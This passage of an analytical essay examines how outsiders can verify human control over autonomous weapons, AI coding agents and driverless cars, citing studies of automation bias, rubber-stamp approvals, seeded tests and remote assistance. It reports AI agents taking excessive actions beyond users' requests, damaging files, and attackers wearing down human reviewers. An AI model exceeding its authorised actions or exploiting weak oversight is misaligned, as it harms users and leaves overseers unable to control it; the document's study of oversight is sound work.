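An outsider could confirm only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, and the reporters photographed the minicomputers inside. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The people who examined it are also on one side of the war. Ukraine could strengthen the case by letting an independent laboratory examine that drone and copy its memory.

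The other reported attack took place in 2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that his company's drones had killed Russian soldiers in "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten drones that cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

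Outsiders can't check Kokhanovskyy's claim because, by his own account, the drones had no link to anyone after launch and "you cannot see the video" (AVBrief, *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). The developers say that destroyed equipment and dead soldiers were found in the area afterwards, according to a Ukrainian-language report, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026). But bodies on a battlefield are poor evidence of which weapon killed them, let alone who selected the target. Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know, but he may also gain from advertising what his drones can do. To decide whether the claim is true, outsiders would need wreckage, code or records from the unit that launched the drones.

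Ukraine's official position does not settle the question. Small Wars Journal states that the country officially fields no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, described Ukrainian tests of such systems in Crimea. Both can be true if testing a weapon in combat does not count as fielding it.

A drone flying without a link in a jammed area can store images and decisions on board, and investigators may recover the drone intact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it becomes "impossible to verify" what such drones saw or targeted, which is a fair description of Chasiv Yar but too strong as a general rule.

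### The UN decision of November 2026

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The wording Løvold quotes does not mention verification. The instrument's content and legal status are not settled, so states would still have to agree on any inspections, and a single state could block them.

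The texts that led up to the decision offered little more. The December 2025 draft would have required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might break the law of war. It gave no outside body a right to inspect weapons or see records. A July 2026 draft required traceability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states to keep the requirement. Traceability could oblige an army to make the kind of record that a glass box would seal, but would not oblige it to show that record to anyone.

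The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. Their chair presented it to diplomats the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair's summary covered the definition of the weapons, existing law, human judgment and control, risk reduction and accountability, but not verification. Austria complained that the experts had deleted important paragraphs, but did not say which ones. Russia wanted each state to decide the specific forms and methods of human control for itself, which would leave inspectors without a common standard.

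Altmann suggests that states could start keeping sealed records voluntarily, before any treaty requires it, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. Ukraine could use this arrangement to support its official position one attack at a time, but the intermediary could not know about drones whose records Ukraine never sealed.

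## Whether human approval is real

Even if an intermediary confirmed that a Ukrainian recording was authentic, and the recording showed that an operator ordered a strike before the drone fired, an outsider would still not know whether the operator had examined the target. A recorded approval therefore doesn't establish *effective control*, which requires a person with the information, time, authority and skill to change the outcome.

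The phrase "in the loop" does not distinguish real human approval from nominal approval. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the human role, so an inattentive operator counts as much as an attentive one. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do so that some critics consider the operator out of the loop altogether.

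### Four conditions and the evidence for each

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) lists questions for officials who review new weapons. They include whether a commander can know enough about where and when the weapon will apply force, what the weapon reports back, and whether the commander can switch it off or change its settings once it is running. DiNapoli cites a similar test from Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In Asaro's test, the person must be trained, well informed and accountable, and have enough time to deliberate. An auditor can look for separate evidence that each condition is met when a person approves what a machine proposes.

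| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Saved screens, and logs of the files the reviewer opened | The request names a command but not its effects |
| Time | Times when the request appeared, when the reviewer answered, and when it became too late to stop the action | More requests than a shift can hold, or answers faster than anyone could read |
| Authority | Past refusals that held, and drills in which a refusal stopped the system | Managers who reverse refusals, or quotas that penalise them |
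| Skill | Good results on cases with known answers, judged without the machine's advice | Reviewers who cannot name the system's common mistakes |

The information condition often fails for AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. An auditor could test for this by asking reviewers, just after they approve an action, what it will change.

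Formal authority is weak evidence of human control if the equipment makes that authority hard to use. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that steering control had shifted to another station by mistake, and the confused crew could not regain it in time. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely. A drill would have been better evidence of who could steer the ship than the duty roster.

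A bad outcome doesn't prove that a condition was missing. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and Ramos had authority, training and several sources that agreed. An auditor who judged control by results alone would wrongly conclude that it was missing here, and would also credit an inattentive reviewer with control when the machine happened to be right.

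### Automation bias

Even people with the necessary skills can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.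 For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. A product on sale would presumably be wrong less often, so these figures may not apply in hospitals, but they show that a reviewer's qualifications are poor evidence that the reviewer will catch errors.

Approval also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work. An auditor should therefore compare the effort needed to approve with the effort needed to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, the approval rate will partly reflect that difference in effort.

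Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than other people. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task. Each cadet made a judgment, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task earlier. The result is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference.

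They also cite earlier research that found people make more of these errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As a machine improves, the person checking it may therefore become more likely to miss its remaining mistakes.

An auditor can measure the bias directly by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, uses this method, which it takes from earlier work. The reviewer must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Approval systems normally show the machine's recommendation first, which makes agreement more likely, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns. Hiding the recommendation at first slows each decision, but an auditor needs to do it only for a sample of decisions.

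Activity logs and reviewers' own confidence can be misleading, so they are no substitute for measuring how many defects reviewers find. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents whose code contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

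### What routine statistics can show

The simplest measure is the time available for each approval. A person who records 400 approvals in an eight-hour shift can spend at most 72 seconds on each, on average, even with no breaks or other work. If a careful check takes five minutes, a claim that the reviewer checked each one carefully cannot be true.

An average also doesn't show how much time went to the decisions that matter. The same reviewer might have approved 300 requests in five seconds each and had up to four and a half minutes for each of the other 100. That could be sensible if the 300 were trivial. An auditor therefore needs to know how long each decision took and how serious it was.

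The number of systems per supervisor also limits the time available for each decision. If one operator watches 20 drones and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator must make 120 decisions an hour. That leaves 30 seconds for each and no time to watch anything else. In practice, the requests would come in bursts. If five drones spot the same convoy at once and each needs an answer within a minute, the operator has time to consider only two of the requests properly. The same arithmetic applies to the remote staff of driverless-taxi fleets.

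Approval rates are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 per cent of the requests deserved approval, a perfect reviewer would produce the same figure. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they give plans more thought, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

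A high override rate (the share of the machine's recommendations that people reject or change) would not settle whether human approval is real either, because people sometimes override a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

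The share of actions that no person approves is more informative, because it directly limits what a developer can claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. By the summer, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A claim that a person approves every action would be false for those sessions, however carefully other users read their prompts.

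Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise, because they interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. This is evidence that some of them are watching, but an interruption does not necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

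Anthropic knows less about agents that its customers build themselves. It estimated that 73 per cent of the actions these agents take through its programming interface have a human involved in some way, which covers much more than approving the action. Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But the company also can't see reviews that take place later in a customer's own systems, and counting those would raise the figure.

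### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for time per decision in war comes from journalists. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported for the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call that an Israeli AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them described the human role as often a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. According to the article, the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

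Common Dreams also reports that the source handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 50 targets would take about 17 minutes. If the account is right, the length of the working day does not fully explain why the checks were so short. With a 10 per cent error rate, about five of those 50 people would be wrongly marked, and a check of their sex would catch only the women among them.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian that Fortune (2024) quoted in part. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful.

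The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the human check could both be accurate, because the military cited its rules and the officer described practice. The statement does not give the time analysts spent per target or how many targets they refused.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide. In a footnote citing a later press report, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. But Abraham's source described how long the officer chose to spend, not a limit imposed by the software. Commanders who accept lower confidence may also accept a quicker check.

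*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess such claims without access to the military's systems. In Zhao's terms, a claim that analysts independently examined every target is undecidable on the public evidence. One officer's recollection counts against it, but outsiders lack the records that would settle it by showing when each name reached an analyst, which intelligence files the analyst opened, and how many names analysts rejected.

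### Planting known errors

Routine records rarely include the correct decision for each case, so they can't show how many mistakes a reviewer missed. In a *seeded test*, evaluators slip recommendations they know are wrong into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches.

If an auditor plants 60 errors and the reviewer catches them all, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 5 per cent. This is because a reviewer with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would have only a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, chance of catching 60 in a row. As a rule of thumb, catching all of *n* planted errors shows, with the same confidence, that the miss rate is below 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 planted errors. If the reviewer misses even three of the 60, the auditor can only say that the miss rate is below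 about 12 per cent.

Anthropic's August post describes what amounts to a large seeded test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would run nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

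The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. But 13.6 per cent is too far from meaningful oversight for these two facts to explain the difference. For this kind of prompt, a recorded approval was almost no evidence that the person had considered the command.

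The design of a seeded test determines what it can prove:

- Someone other than the developer should write the errors and keep the answers, or the developer could plant only obvious ones.
- They should resemble the system's real mistakes in kind and difficulty, because catching crude errors says little about subtle ones.
- They should be rare. A reviewer who meets a planted error every few minutes will be unusually alert. At one in every 100 requests, a reviewer who handles 400 a day would need 15 days to see 60.
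- The auditor should also count good recommendations that the reviewer refuses, since someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

With weapons, a false target in a live queue could get someone killed if the test's safeguard failed, so an army could plant errors in exercises instead. Operators usually know when they are in an exercise and may concentrate harder, so a poor result would be strong evidence against effective control and a good one weaker evidence for it.

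### How practice declines while the promise stays the same

A company can technically keep its promise of human approval while its reviewers gradually stop checking. Abraham's article contains an apparent example. In a passage carried by Common Dreams, a source called B. recalled that staff at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only whether the target was a man. Either routine would produce a human approval.

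Suppose a firm's reviewers overrode 200 of 5,000 decisions (4 per cent) in one quarter and 100 of 5,000 (2 per cent) in the next. If nothing had changed and the decisions were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times. Something almost certainly changed, but we can't tell what from the override rate. All the lower rows in this invented example produce the same 100 overrides, assuming that reviewers override only real errors.

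| What happened | Errors by the machine | Share that reviewers catch | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 250 | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| The machine improved | 125 | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| Reviewers stopped looking | 250 | 40% | 100 | 150 |
| The machine improved and reviewers relaxed | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

The last row is the most worrying, given the evidence that people check accurate machines less carefully. The machine there makes fewer errors than before, but twice as many errors reach the outside world. A developer could truthfully report a better model and a lower override rate, and most readers would take both as good news.

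Seeded tests help to separate these explanations. Suppose the auditor plants 60 errors each quarter and reviewers initially catch about 48. If they still catch about 48 in a later quarter, they are as alert as before, and the machine has probably improved or the work has become easier. If they catch only 24 or 30, they have become less alert. To estimate how many errors get through, the auditor could have experts recheck a random sample of approved decisions.

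Anthropic's own figures are similarly hard to interpret. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post from 2026, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half. Newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have grown less careful, or the company may have counted differently. Anthropic published no seeded test from the earlier period that could distinguish between these explanations. Its August test could serve as a baseline for later tests that use the same method.

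Human approval can also decline when a developer changes default settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier checks actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, instead of the user being asked for approval. Business customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. The new default doesn't contradict the company's 2025 statement that humans should retain control, particularly before high-stakes decisions, because the statement doesn't specify who approves a command. But the statement's example was Claude Code asking first, which it no longer does by default on those plans. An outsider who follows only the published policies would miss this change.

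### Whether approving everything makes oversight worse

Anthropic defends auto mode as safer than asking for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the general argument by comparing two systems that refer actions to a human reviewer, one five times a day and the other 500. By the 300th routine request, the reviewer of the busier system is tired and used to clicking "approve", and so is more likely to approve a dangerous action. On this view, each unnecessary request uses up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones, and past some point more requests make the system less safe.

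The test with 1,053 testers supports this argument, since their performance fell as the prompts accumulated. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Attackers may also deliberately target reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, and should not require them to approve every action.

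Alternatives to having a person approve each action can also fail, sometimes more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and another relied on automated review. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for reading private data.

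The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed each action. The rules themselves rarely let excessive actions through. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan's result is therefore evidence against assuming that people pay closer attention when they see fewer prompts. It is weaker evidence against firm limits set in advance, because few participants set any.

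Differences between the two experiments could explain their results. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, phrased in terms of everyday consequences, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw a long series of technical commands, only one of which was dangerous. People may well be useful reviewers when requests are few, clear and often wrong. Most commercial agents produce many obscure requests that are nearly always right, and people may well review those poorly.

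Automated checks also miss things. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic conceded that the switch to automated checks was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts do not make people safer, but noted that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the later test. He also wanted more independent confirmation that it resists hidden malicious instructions.

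A supervisor who is only monitoring a system may also notice a mistake too late to recall an email or a missile, which is a good reason to keep individual approval for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 5,000 actions in a day would make 40 requests for approval, and a reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have up to 12 minutes for each. Software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, so an auditor would also have to test that software by giving it irreversible actions that look routine and counting how many reach a person.

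A developer that switches from having a person approve each action to batch approval or monitoring may make its product safer, but it has to change its claim. "A person approves every action" is false once a classifier approves most of them, even if the classifier catches more problems. For weapons, approving a batch means approving an area or a group of targets, and the people there have reason to care whether anyone looked at them individually.

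## How much remote staff steer driverless cars

Driverless-car firms say that software does the driving. One way to check is to ask how often the software needs help from a person. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator, put that question to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, but none of the seven answered it.

### What the seven firms disclosed

Markey sent each firm 14 questions (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In one, he asked how often remote sessions take place, for example per mile or per trip, and what share of them lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. His office published the replies in a single file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a letter from the driverless lorry developer Aurora. The office published its own findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat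 Operators* (2026).

In the table, delay means the time a message takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote staff.

| Firm | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Delay | Reason for withholding the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | The rate "varies", and operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | The rate keeps changing, firms count differently, and the figure is confidential |
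| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back | None given |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds | Security, privacy and trade secrets |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | No, but it has an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Trade secrets, and the raw number is "not material" |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst | None given |

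Waymo argued that publishing how often its cars ask for help would show competitors how fast its engineering is progressing. This is plausible, since a falling rate per mile would suggest improving software, but the public would want the figure for the same reason. May Mobility is right that figures counted in different ways could mislead, though a common definition would solve this. Nuro's security argument is hard to apply to an average, because knowing how often cars ask for help would not obviously help anyone attack them.

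Waymo also objected that counting requests for help exaggerates the human role, because its software resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. Markey had allowed for this by also asking how often human input changed the car's plan, but Waymo withheld that figure too.

Motional came closest to giving a figure. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. The change suggests that its software got better at driving around such obstacles, but the share could have fallen even if the total number of interactions rose.

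All seven firms told Markey that they log remote sessions or the staff's inputs, so they could probably calculate the rate. Outsiders can't settle the question because the firms don't share the records.

### Delay, licences and staff abroad

Markey's office treated delay as a safety risk and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledged that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. Delay should matter less there, because the car's software keeps driving. A Waymo agent takes seconds to read and answer a request, so the extra tenth of a second when the agent is abroad adds little. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not give Markey a figure for its delay.

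Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, although Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Markey's office argued that anyone who influences a car on American roads should generally hold an American licence. That requirement is a reasonable minimum, but a licence is weak evidence that someone will answer a particular question correctly, as a case in Texas had already shown.

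### What Tesla and Waymo staff can do

Tesla says its remote staff can do more than advise. They may change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and take direct control as a last resort. Tesla wrote in one answer that they can take over only at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. Either way, taking direct control is remote driving under the SAE definitions, even if it is slow and rare. Tesla did not disclose how often it happens.

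Waymo says in its letter that its agents advise the software "but do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Their tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject a path as unsafe, and Waymo gave the example of a car that waited for a cyclist to pass before following a suggestion.

The tool for moving a stopped car is harder to reconcile with that sentence. It would let an agent prompt a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at fixed steering angles. Waymo calls this an additional safeguard and wrote in February that nobody had used it outside training. Anyone who used it would decide when the car moved and in roughly what direction, which is close to driving it.

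The word "directly" also allows a great deal of indirect influence. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reported that a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. By SAE's definitions the agent was giving assistance, though a bystander might reasonably have said that the agent moved the car.

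### The school bus in Austin

Eleven days earlier, a remote agent's one-word answer had led to an illegal manoeuvre. The board described the event in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

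This account is consistent with Waymo's sentence, because the agent never steered the car. But the car had stopped, and it set off again after the agent gave it a wrong answer. A reader who took "advice" to mean something the car could safely do without would have underestimated the agent's influence.

The case also weakens the assurance that software will reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But when it requests help identifying something, its own reading may not be good enough, so it has less to check the answer against. The board has not explained why the software accepted the bad advice in this case.

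Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US licence or had seen outdated images because of a slow connection. The board had already said the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo reports its shorter delay. A ban on overseas staff would not have prevented this mistake, and a limit on delay probably wouldn't have either.

Outsiders learned of the case partly because the school bus had external cameras, which gave the school district a record of what the car did that was independent of Waymo's. The cameras could not have recorded the agent's reply. Markey had asked every firm to describe crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo withheld that information as confidential in a letter dated five weeks after the event.

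Waymo responded to the National Transportation Safety Board's findings by saying it appreciated the board's work, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The company had earlier refused the school district's request to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The board was still working on the probable cause when it published its report, and it later began investigating another school bus pass, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

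### Whether the software fix worked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating the same problem separately. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over software that could make them drive on after slowing or stopping for a school bus. It said it had installed the fix by 17 November. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

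On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

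Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden. Nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if cars had become less likely to pass a bus. Waymo's reply is based on citations, and a pass leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and issues one. The months since March also include the summer holiday.

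NHTSA also plans to determine what caused the later incidents. If it publishes how many followed a remote agent's answer, outsiders will have the first count of this kind of error. Changing the driving software would not by itself stop remote agents from giving wrong answers.

### What 70 agents could do

Waymo disclosed enough for outsiders to calculate an upper limit on how often its staff help. In February it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, one agent could answer 120 an hour, and all 70 could answer 8,400. With 3,000 cars on the road, that is at most 2.8 answers per car per hour.

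The 30 seconds is an assumption, since Waymo says only that a request takes "a matter of seconds". The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Most answers per car per hour |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds per request, all cars active, agents always busy | 2.8 |
| 10 seconds per request | 8.4 |
| 2 minutes per request | 0.7 |
| Only half the cars active | 5.6 |
| Agents busy half the time | 1.4 |

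The true rate could be far below any of these figures. The 70 agents seem to include the team that deals with collisions, police and towing, which leaves less time for ordinary requests. The limit also applies only to requests that agents answer, so cars could send many more if the software resolves most of them before an agent responds.

A calculation based on total working time needs fewer assumptions. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo reported about 400,000 paid trips a week, so the agents have at most 106 seconds for each. The cars drive about ten miles per paid trip, including the miles they run empty, which nobody could drive in 106 seconds. If Waymo's figures are right, its remote staff cannot be doing most of the driving, though they could still be answering three questions on every trip.

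All the inputs come from Waymo, but a regulator could check the number of agents against payroll and shift records without seeing trade secrets about the software.

Averages also don't show when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. If 1,593 requests had arrived together, 70 agents spending 30 seconds on each would have needed more than 11 minutes to answer them all.

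The ratio is worth tracking as the fleet grows. NHTSA's query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a fleet of almost 4,000. Claims Journal links to reports that the company plans to reach 20,000. At one agent for every 43 cars, it would then need about 467 agents on duty. If it manages with far fewer, either each car needs less help or the staff are under more pressure, and waiting times would help show which.

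### Why an intervention rate can mislead

Suppose two firms each report on 1,000 miles of driving. The figures are invented.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 100 | 10 |
| Requests the software resolved before anyone answered | 85 | 0 |
| Answers about the cabin or passengers | 12 | 1 |
| Answers that changed the driving plan | 3 | 9 |

Firm A's cars request help ten times as often as the other firm's, but remote staff change the cars' plans only a third as often. Ranking the firms by requests would therefore wrongly suggest that staff steer Firm A's cars more. A rule that rewarded low request rates could also lead to cars that guess when they should stop and request help, as the Austin car rightly did.

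Requests also differ in urgency. An agent who checks for litter and an agent who decides whether a bus is loading children have each handled one request. Even the second number would not show how often the answers were wrong, and one wrong answer about a school bus matters more than many correct answers about litter.

The firms don't agree on what to count, either. Motional told Markey that it has no "remote assistance operators", only "remote vehicle assistance", although its agents approve plans and suggest paths. May Mobility says that its software always remains in control, but its agents can approve manoeuvres that take a car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", which puts a person in the loop for those manoeuvres. Zoox staff monitor the fleet, while Waymo says its agents do not. A count of requests might leave out cases where a Zoox employee notices a problem before the car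 sends a request.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, California tried to measure human intervention with a different figure, the number of *disengagements*. Under its 2018 rules, firms testing automated cars reported this number each year, along with the miles they had driven. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required it, including when a test driver had to take over at once.

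The number of disengagements a firm reported depended partly on the test driver's judgment, since a cautious driver would take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A firm testing on busy city streets would also probably report more disengagements than one testing on quiet roads. The reporting requirement covered only vehicles on testing permits, so a firm stopped reporting once it moved to commercial service, when passengers had the most reason to want the figure.

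Disengagement counts were an even worse measure of remote assistance. A car stays in autonomous mode when it requests advice, so its developer could report no disengagements even if the car requested a person's help every mile.

California abolished these reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Firms must instead report miles travelled, system failures and *immobilisations*. Those still testing must also report hard braking. An immobilisation occurs when a car stops in a live traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. The firm must report how long the car was stopped and what the firm tried before a person took over. Previously, the state learned of such stops from social media and the news.

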